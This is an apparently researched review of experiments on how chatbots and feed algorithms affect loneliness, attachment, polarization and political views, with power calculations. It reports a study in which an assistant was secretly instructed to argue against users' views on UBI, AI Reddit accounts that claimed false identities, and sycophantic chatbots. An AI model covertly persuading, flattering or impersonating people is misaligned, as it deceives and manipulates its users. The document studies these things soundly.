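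Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. This comparison is useful for judging size, but it doesn't show that a week of re-ranking undoes three years of polarization. A change that builds up over three years may well last, whereas they measured their effects a day after the treatment ended. If the effect disappears within days, even a permanent change to the feed would produce a gap that stays at about 2 degrees instead of growing.

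It is also puzzling that the two effects were about equal, since the cut in hostile posts was about four times as large as the increase in percentage terms. The inserted posts may have been more striking than those people normally see, or the first few hostile posts each day may account for most of the effect. Chance could also explain this, because both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. The intervals imply minimum detectable effects of roughly 3 degrees, slightly more than the study found, and such studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Feelings did move in the predicted direction in both experiments, which is reassuring.

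The browser extension worked only on computers, and participants had to use X from the web for the duration of the experiment. It could also re-rank only the posts X had already sent, so the extra hostile posts had to come from other participants. But researchers can use this method without a platform's permission, which platforms rarely give, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as emphasizing that the team removed nothing from anyone's feed, because of concerns about censorship.

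### Why the three results can all be right

Neither the Meta experiment nor the study by Gauthier and colleagues detected a change in affective polarization when a chronological feed replaced a ranked one. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but also contained more from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have had opposite effects on people's feelings toward the other party. Only Piccardi and colleagues found an effect, and they avoided this mixture by re-ranking only hostile posts.

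The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization and party identification in one index, and their figures imply a minimum detectable effect of about 0.05 SD on that index. If people's ratings of the opposing party have an SD of 20 degrees, a shift of 2 degrees is 0.1 SD. The study would probably have detected a shift of 0.1 SD in the whole index, but it could have missed a shift in feelings alone, because party identification hardly changes in seven weeks and would have diluted the effect.

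The results differ most clearly on political opinions, which shifted on X but not on Facebook or Instagram. Opinions on X shifted only when people switched the algorithm on, and the Meta experiment only switched it off. X in 2023 was also a more political platform with a different owner, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts, so opinions shifted to the right. Guess and colleagues mainly looked for changes in the distance between the two sides, which could stay the same if an algorithm moved everyone slightly to the right.

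## Assigning people to use a chatbot for days or weeks

The feed experiments altered systems that people already used. Chatbot researchers have more often recruited people to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day and randomized which one each person got. They can then measure loneliness or attachment repeatedly as people continue using it. But most of these trials, like the five-day study of personalized chatbots, compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show the effect of using a chatbot rather than not using one.

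### Nine groups, all with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known trial, alongside a separate analysis of ChatGPT's logs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

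The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, at least among lighter users, and that personal conversations seemed to leave people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (also 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, and this result should replace the earlier ones.

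One weakness of the March analysis was that it adjusted for how long each person spent with the chatbot. Time spent differed between the conditions, so it was partly a result of the assignment, and adjusting for it can create a false effect. For example, if lonely people chat for longer, and voice makes everyone chat for five more minutes without affecting loneliness, then adjusting for time would make voice appear to reduce loneliness.

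| | Minutes a day, text | Minutes a day, voice | Loneliness score, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonelier half | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Less lonely half | 5 | 10 | 40 |

The text and voice groups both average 50. But among people who chat for 10 minutes a day, text users score 60 and voice users score 40, so adjusting for chat time would make voice appear to lower scores by 20 points.

The lack of a significant difference between assigned modes doesn't rule out small effects. With about 327 people per mode, the minimum detectable effect between two modes is around 0.22 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores.

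In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. They were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more dependence and problematic use, although the coefficients in the March version were no larger than 0.06. These are correlations. Randomization made the voice and text groups alike at the start, but nobody was assigned to heavier use, so heavy and light users may already have differed. For example, someone whose partner has just moved out may feel lonelier and chat more for that reason. To measure the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to randomize the amount, for instance by capping some people at five minutes a day and paying others to chat for thirty.

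Across all nine groups, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so these changes can't be attributed to ChatGPT. Every group could have moved in the same direction because a holiday was approaching, because participants answered the same questions repeatedly, or because of regression to the mean if people had signed up when they were unusually lonely.

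### Control groups without a chatbot

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include such a group. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing *New York Times* word games. Both tasks involve typing alone at a screen, so the comparison isolates the effect of the conversation fairly well.

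Loneliness did not differ between the groups. The Replika users reported more desire for social contact, on a scale from 1 to 5, on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. The questions were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so a higher score could reflect either more interest in seeing friends or an unmet need for company. The two differences were among 15 comparisons (five outcomes at three surveys), so the finding needs replication.

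The result for loneliness is weak evidence of no effect, because only 155 people finished and a study of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people had daily emotional conversations with a chatbot while 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

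A larger trial had a no-chatbot group but made little use of it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, and those with the neutral one at 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people.

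The paper concludes that sycophantic AI reduces social satisfaction, but the gap between the two chatbot groups would look the same if the neutral chatbot had raised satisfaction instead. Comparing them with the no-chatbot group can't show which happened, because that group answered surveys only at the start and end, while the researchers tracked social satisfaction weekly. Both of those surveys measured how much participants felt understood by other people, but the main results compare only the sycophantic and neutral chatbots on this measure, with no significant difference.

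Even in a good control group of this kind, people can keep using assistants other than the study's chatbot unless the researchers forbid it. The study therefore compares using its chatbot with ordinary life, which for many people already includes AI.

### Randomizing the kind of chatbot, not the amount of use

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing personal interest. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 produced five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults and asked them to talk with the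 chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The dose in this trial is the chatbot's warmth, and everyone had the same schedule. The trial can therefore show that a warmer chatbot causes more attachment, but not that more hours of use do. Attachment and appeal peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, a pattern that a trial of only the two extremes would not have shown.

To study exposure (the number of sessions), Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The table compares the effects of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

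| | After four weeks of sessions | A month after one session |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +1.29 (not significant) |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.93 | +0.88 (not significant) |

The two trials don't establish whether the effects needed repetition, because the researchers did not randomize people between them and surveyed them at different times. People in the long trial answered just after their last conversation, so a single session might have had a similar effect that wore off within the month. Surveying the long-trial group again a month after it finished would help separate the effect of repetition from that of recency.

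Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the conversation topic. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics, by 0.06 SD (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). Compared with the single-session participants, the politics group had improved and the emotional group was about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm, but the comparison with single-session participants wasn't randomized.

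### Telling a jump from a trend

A warm chatbot could change people in the first conversation, or a little more with each one. Researchers who measure outcomes after every session can separate the two by fitting a model like this:

score = a + b·W + c·s + d·W·s

W is 1 for people with a warm chatbot and 0 for people with a cold one, and s is the number of sessions since the first. The jump, b, is the gap between the two groups after the first conversation. The trend in the cold group, c, combines the effect of talking to any chatbot with the effects of the season and survey fatigue, so it isn't a causal estimate. The extra trend in the warm group is d. Because people are randomly assigned to a chatbot, b and d are causal estimates of the difference between the chatbots.

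In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones after the first session. Ratings then fell by 0.17 points a session for warm chatbots and rose by 0.19 for cold ones, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points a session (d = −0.36). The model predicts a gap of 11 − 19 × 0.36 = 4.2 points by the twentieth session, which matches the reported gap of 4. A company that tested only one session would have overestimated the warm chatbots' lasting advantage almost threefold.

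Ibrahim and colleagues found mostly sudden rather than gradual effects. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so it isn't evidence of a gradual shift. However, people's sense that the chatbot understood them did rise faster in the sycophantic group.

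In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, nearly all the change was in c, the trend shared by all groups. Closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points a session in the unpersonalized group, and personalization changed that rate by no more than 0.03, which was not significant. Some of the rise may have come from the assigned daily topics rather than repeated exposure, if later topics invited more intimate conversation. In the four-week trial, participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.70 points a week across all conditions. The shared trend evidently depends heavily on the setting, which is a good reason not to read it as the effect of chatbots in general.

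A trend also means little if the question's meaning changes during the study. Every Friday, Kirk and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by 1.92 points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as growing attachment, but most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations had finished for good. People may have been sad about that without having grown more attached each week.

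The paper also sorts participants by their individual trends and reports that 23.0% showed signs of "dependency formation", meaning that they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About 25% would have landed in that group if each trend had been equally likely to rise or fall at random. The randomized comparison is more informative, and implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

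### Paid and prescribed use

The table shows how little use these trials involved.

| Trial | What researchers randomized | Prescribed use | Group without the study's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Mode and kind of conversation | At least 2.3 hours over 28 days | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | At least 3.5 hours over 21 days | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 1.7 to 3.3 hours over four weeks | No |
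| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 12 conversations over three weeks | Yes, surveyed twice |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Kind of personalization | 1.3 to 1.7 hours over five days | No |

Some people talk to a companion app for that long in one evening. Participants were also paid. Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 for completing the study, plus bonuses for using the chatbot or games on at least five days a week. Pay reduces survivorship bias because it retains people who would otherwise have quit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the final session. But paying participants also means the averages include many people who would never have chosen to talk to a chatbot every day, and who may react differently from people who seek one out.

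Paying participants can't compensate for asking more of one group than another. About 16% of the chatbot users Ibrahim and colleagues recruited didn't complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of the no-chatbot group missed one of their two surveys. Selective dropout is therefore more likely to bias comparisons with the no-chatbot group than comparisons between chatbots.

Few of the new users seem to have formed a habit. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it after the study, compared with 62% of the word-game group, though some of the players may have been doing the puzzles before the study began. Three or four weeks is also short compared with the median times of about two months that Singh and colleagues found for forming health habits. The ChatGPT trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so it missed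 any change during that week.

Most of the outcomes are self-reports, which don't always agree with behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues counted personal disclosures in the conversations and found that they increased faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, although those users did not report that their conversations were more intimate than other users did. Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end, and 44% did. Overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones, even though they reported more sadness about losing the warm ones.

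### From weeks to years

These trials give good evidence that a chatbot's style can change how people feel about it within weeks, and often within one session. They found much less effect on wellbeing. The most precise estimate, from Kirk and colleagues, is that relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is strong evidence against a large effect after four weeks, but it doesn't rule out a steady decline of 0.01 SD a week, which would total only 0.04 SD by then.

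Extrapolating the measured trends is no more reliable. If the gap between how engaging people found the warm and cold chatbots kept shrinking by 0.36 points a session, the warm ones would become less engaging than the cold ones after about 12 more sessions. By session 200 they would be about 60 points behind, which is hard to believe, so the trend must level off at some point.

When drift builds up steadily, making a trial longer is far more efficient than adding people. Without adjusting for starting scores, a two-group trial would need about 19,600 people to reliably detect a drift of 0.04 SD after four weeks. After a year, the same weekly drift would reach 0.52 SD, and about 116 people would be enough if they all kept to their assignment, whether a chatbot or none, for the whole year.

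## Eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued a political view

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether an assistant can slowly change what its users believe. It measured a political belief among people who could talk to an assistant about anything they liked. For some of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. Most of the other chatbot trials measured feelings such as loneliness or attachment, and several assigned the topics of conversation.

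### The settling-in period and the three groups

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads. They emailed invitations to about five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people signed up. Those who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences.

Participants used the new assistant for four weeks before any instruction about UBI, and earned money for weekly tasks such as planning a trip. People may be easier to persuade once they know and trust an assistant, and average trust did rise slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups:

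- The covert group (1,422 people) got an assistant with the secret instruction for eight weeks.
- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary assistant.
- The open-conversation group (632 people) also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view of UBI.

The secret instruction told the assistant to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty and to add one or two sentences for or against UBI. It could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave UBI out if no natural opening came up. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

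Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday subjects, which gives an assistant more chances to bring it up than abortion or immigration would. AI companies also have some reason to promote it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that studies it as a response to job losses from AI.

Every week, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with a statement in favour of UBI. The final survey added two similar items, and participants answered all three before and after a conversation with a chatbot inside the survey. For the covert and control groups, this conversation was about autumn.

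A positive score meant that a person had moved away from their original view, toward the side the assistant argued. Comparison with the control group removes regression to the mean, which could otherwise have looked like persuasion. But repeating the question may itself have led people in every group to stick to one answer, and the comparison can't remove that effect.

### A tenfold gap

After eight weeks, the covert group had moved 0.034 SD toward the side its assistant argued for (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), compared with everyone who had used the ordinary assistant. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). On a yes-or-no version of one item, support for a UBI of $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point in the covert group and 21 points after the open conversation.

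The covert result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had registered in advance. Its standard error implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.05 SD, so the study was slightly too small to find an effect of this size reliably. The true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate, but in either case it is far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

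The weekly surveys showed no growth in the shift. Their estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none differed significantly from zero. These results make rapid growth unlikely, but the surveys would probably have missed slow growth. A shift that grew steadily to 0.034 SD over eight weeks would gain only about 0.004 SD a week, well below the standard error of 0.017 to 0.020 SD on each weekly estimate.

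### Four in ten never heard the argument

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the assistant's home page for all three groups. By the end, the share had risen to 60%. Overall, the assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

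To estimate the effect on the people the argument reached, Velez and colleagues counted participants who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The secret instruction raised this share by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, then:

average effect = share reached because of the instruction × effect on those reached

0.034 = 0.51 × effect, so effect ≈ 0.07 SD

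The paper's own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136).

This calculation assumes that assignment to the covert group never kept anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. That is easy to accept, because fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary assistant had such a conversation. It also assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations that argued the assigned side. This is less certain, because some participants saw UBI mentioned only in replies that hedged, and those replies may have influenced them too. Dividing instead by the 60% who saw any mention gives about 0.06 SD, so the conclusion barely changes. Even among those reached, the effect was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation.

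More exposure did not seem to strengthen the covert effect. The researchers replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would find a chance to argue its view. During the experiment, participants in the top third of predictions had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the covert effect was no larger for participants with higher predictions.

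This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study could easily have missed a real difference. If opinions moved in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations, an average effect of 0.034 SD would imply about 0.05 SD in the top third and 0.02 SD in the bottom third. With around 840 people in each third, the standard error of that difference would be roughly 0.04 SD, which is larger than the difference itself.

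### Why a passing remark persuades less than a conversation

The strong effect of the open conversation fits other short experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

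AI moved people about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

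Much of the AI's advantage appears to come from the number of factual claims it made. Without restrictions, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

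A covert assistant can hardly use this method. In the UBI experiment, covert conversations that mentioned UBI had a median of 54 words in sentences naming it, compared with 212 in open conversations. The restricted AI sent messages of about 55 words, but it sent around six per conversation, all on the same subject.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In the third week of the settling-in period, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on whether social media is good for people. They paid all participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed either to emphasize the benefits of social media or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one. Covert persuasion worked much better when the subject was certain to come up and the assistant could discuss it at length.

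### Minutes for one effect, weeks for the other

Timing also makes the comparison between 0.034 and 0.36 SD uneven. People in the open-conversation group answered the final questions within minutes of the argument, while some people in the covert group had last seen UBI mentioned weeks earlier. If persuasion fades, this difference explains part of the gap.

The table shows the covert effect for groups of people who had recently written something that could have led the assistant to raise UBI.

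| Last opening before the final survey | People | Covert effect | Effect among those reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Within seven days | 1,834 | 0.059 SD | 0.087 SD |
| All respondents | 2,566 | 0.034 SD | 0.068 SD |

The pattern is consistent with the effect fading over time, and even the largest figure is only about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. But the researchers devised this analysis after seeing the main results, and they didn't randomly assign who had a recent opening. People who talk about money on the day of a survey may differ from those who don't. UBI was also mentioned in only 11% of conversations with an opening, so most people in the top row had probably not read an argument about it recently. That makes recency a less convincing explanation for their larger shift.

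The social media experiment gives better evidence on fading because the researchers kept asking the same questions after removing the instructions. The table applies the same rate of fading to the open conversation about UBI.

| Time since the first measurement | Effect on views of social media | Share remaining | 0.36 SD after the same fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 SD | 100% | 0.36 SD |
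| 3 weeks | 0.101 SD | 60% | 0.22 SD |
| 8 weeks | 0.060 SD | 36% | 0.13 SD |
| About 9 weeks | 0.027 SD | 16% | 0.06 SD |

The later estimates are imprecise, and the last two are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Effects on views of UBI may also fade at a different rate. Still, going by the table, timing seems to explain only part of the gap. Three weeks after an open conversation, about 0.22 SD of its effect would remain, three times the covert effect among those reached. After nine weeks the two effects would be similar in size, although by then a covert effect would have faded too unless the assistant kept arguing.

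Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again four weeks after the final survey, which would have shown how much of each effect lasted. They cancelled this follow-up because the covert effect was so small. The decision is understandable, but the follow-up would have been just as useful for the open conversation, whose effect of 0.36 SD is the one most likely to alarm people.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About 15% of the AI's effect from a single conversation therefore remained months later.

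How fast the effect fades matters even more for predicting what a covert assistant would do over a year. If the covert push in the UBI experiment were constant and its effect never faded, 0.034 SD after eight weeks would become 0.22 SD after a year. If the effect faded by about 16% a week, the rate implied by the first three weeks of the social media results, it would level off near 0.05 SD. A year-long experiment with the same number of people could easily distinguish these two outcomes.

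### What participants noticed

Compared with the control group, people in the covert group agreed slightly more that the assistant was "trying to persuade" them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. By contrast, the open conversation raised the feeling of being persuaded by 1.55 SD.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company could lose customers if it tried covert persuasion. Their only evidence for this is what people said they would do. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others during the eight weeks and trusted the assistant about as much. Participants were paid for their conversations, which gave them a reason to continue that ordinary customers lack. They had also learned from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than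 usual.

### Whether persuasive moments are rare

Velez and colleagues interpret the experiment to mean that assistants have little influence on political beliefs in practice, because persuasive conversations seldom happen. They cite Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, which found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

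Two essays from the same autumn make similar arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to read long arguments. He points to a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbot texted voters and got replies from only 1.7%. He also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated political advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

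The reply rate is good evidence that strangers' chatbots struggle to start conversations. The polling error is much weaker evidence, because many things affect an election and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation. Neither reveals much about slow drift. People already give their own assistant plenty of attention. Participants in the UBI experiment did so at least ten times in a paid week, but they seldom discussed anything related to UBI. A gradual change in beliefs over several years also wouldn't appear as a late swing that polls had missed.

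### What one restrained instruction leaves open

The experiment tested one cautious instruction on one issue, so it can't show what a more determined company could achieve. The assistant could spend only a sentence or two on UBI, and a second model checked its remarks and deleted some that seemed forced. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that companies could also train a model to be more persuasive, or have it draw on biased sources, and that people outside the study may use an assistant for much longer than four weeks.

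In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) adds that ethical limits can make experiments understate what models can do. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The accounts appear to have been more persuasive than about 98% of users, and some claimed false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of AI persuasion in the real world than to the experiments. The Reddit users had also invited others to argue with them, so the result doesn't show that AI could persuade people who hadn't.

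An assistant could also push in the same direction on many issues. If it shifted 20 political opinions by 0.034 SD each, and the correlation between any two of them was 0.3, a person's average position across all 20 would move by about 0.06 SD, less than twice the shift on a single issue. If the assistant raised every issue as often as UBI, up to two-thirds of conversations would contain a political remark, and users would surely notice.

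Users would find it harder to notice a slant in answers to questions they had raised themselves. In the same Anthropic data, about 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone with ten conversations a week would have about 30 of these a year, though a minority of users probably accounts for most of them. In these conversations, an assistant could argue at length, as it did about social media, without changing the subject. The UBI experiment didn't test this. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect such a slant by regularly sending an assistant the same questions and comparing its answers.

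Persuasion was probably also easier than normal because participants were paid to keep chatting, the researchers added prompts about the economy, and opinions on the issue should change easily. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues and in prominent elections, but they accept that an effect of 1 percentage point could matter in a close election.

The experiment is strong evidence that a few scattered remarks do not change political opinions much within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about years of use, because it ended before anyone could tell whether the small shift was fading, stable or growing. Hackenburg and colleagues also say future experiments should test repeated conversations, since nobody yet knows whether these would only sustain an effect or make it larger.

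## Two weeks without AI assistants, and what small samples and dropout do to the answer

The chatbot trials gave people an assistant and measured what followed. By 2026 many people had already been using one for years, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports that stopping made them slightly less lonely. Because the effect is small and a fifth of the participants dropped out, the study also illustrates how sample size and dropout limit what an experiment can show.

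### Fourteen days against one

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical questions, through Prolific, an online research platform. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. Giving the control group a short break made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected. An OpenAI grant helped pay participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis.

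Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI websites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including ones sent from a phone. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers also asked people whether they had cheated. Among those who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had kept fully to their break.

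The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break |
|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Social support | +0.10 SD |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD (not significant) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 SD (not significant) |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD |

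Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. In short daily surveys, the two-week group reported seeing more people, and the gap between the groups widened by 0.014 SD a day.

Oddly, the effect on loneliness was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, by 0.43 SD, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. People may have cut back on other assistants, or misjudged their own use. The effect may also have lasted because they kept up with friends they had started seeing again. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) reports a large and persistent drop in Facebook use after an earlier experiment in which 580 people deactivated Facebook for four weeks.

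Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily time spent with AI made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. That would fit slow drift, but if exposure simply added up, an hour a day should matter more than 15 minutes. Account age was also not randomized, so people who signed up early may have different jobs or friends from those who signed up recently.

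### What removal reveals

A new user has no AI habit to interrupt, but someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes for two years may have forgotten that they used to phone their mother instead, and only taking the assistant away would reveal this. Dora Zhao, the study's lead author, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many experiments had already looked at people starting to use AI and that her team wanted to understand sustained use.

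When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% described little or no change.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on such habits. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to work without language models for four days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Several participants were reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden. One feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks questions they could easily look up. Some who did ask a person found the answer more useful than a chatbot's. Participants also underestimated how long their work would take without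 AI. With ten participants and no control group, the study can't show how common these habits are or whether AI caused them. But a survey about AI use would probably have missed them, because the participants had barely noticed them before.

### Why quitting may not be the reverse of starting

Giving up ChatGPT may not have the opposite effect of taking it up, so this result doesn't show that taking it up makes people 0.10 SD lonelier. On X, switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect of switching it on, and there are several reasons to expect a similar asymmetry here.

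Habits can persist after people stop using the system that formed them. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of a teenager who has learned from two years of social media to compare herself constantly with others. Three weeks without social media may do little to change that habit.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which 1,222 people solved arithmetic and reading problems. Those who had AI help and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it. A deactivation study compares people who have just lost AI with people who still have it, so its results include any such effect.

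Felton's main objection is that in nearly all such trials, one person stops using AI while everyone around them continues. If a whole office stopped, colleagues would ask each other more questions, and even someone who had never used AI would have more conversations. Felton recommends randomizing whole groups, such as schools, to measure these effects.

Some evidence on the effects of using a chatbot, rather than giving one up, agrees with Zhao and colleagues. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier. But most of the ChatGPT users mainly gave up help with tasks, not conversation.

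### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if there is a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To work out how many people this takes, they start from the standard error, which is how far an estimate typically lands from the truth by chance. With n people in each of two groups, and the outcome in SD units:

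standard error = √(2 × (1 − r²) / n)

Here r is the correlation between people's starting and final scores. If lonely people mostly stay lonely, r is high, and adjusting for starting scores removes much of the noise.

An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push half of all estimates below the line. For 80% of them to clear it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Calling the true effect d and rearranging gives:

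n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

The table applies this to effects of different sizes.

| True effect (d) | Example | People per group, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD | Two weeks of drift at 0.01 SD a week | 39,200 | 29,400 | 20,000 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,600 | 10,200 | 6,900 |
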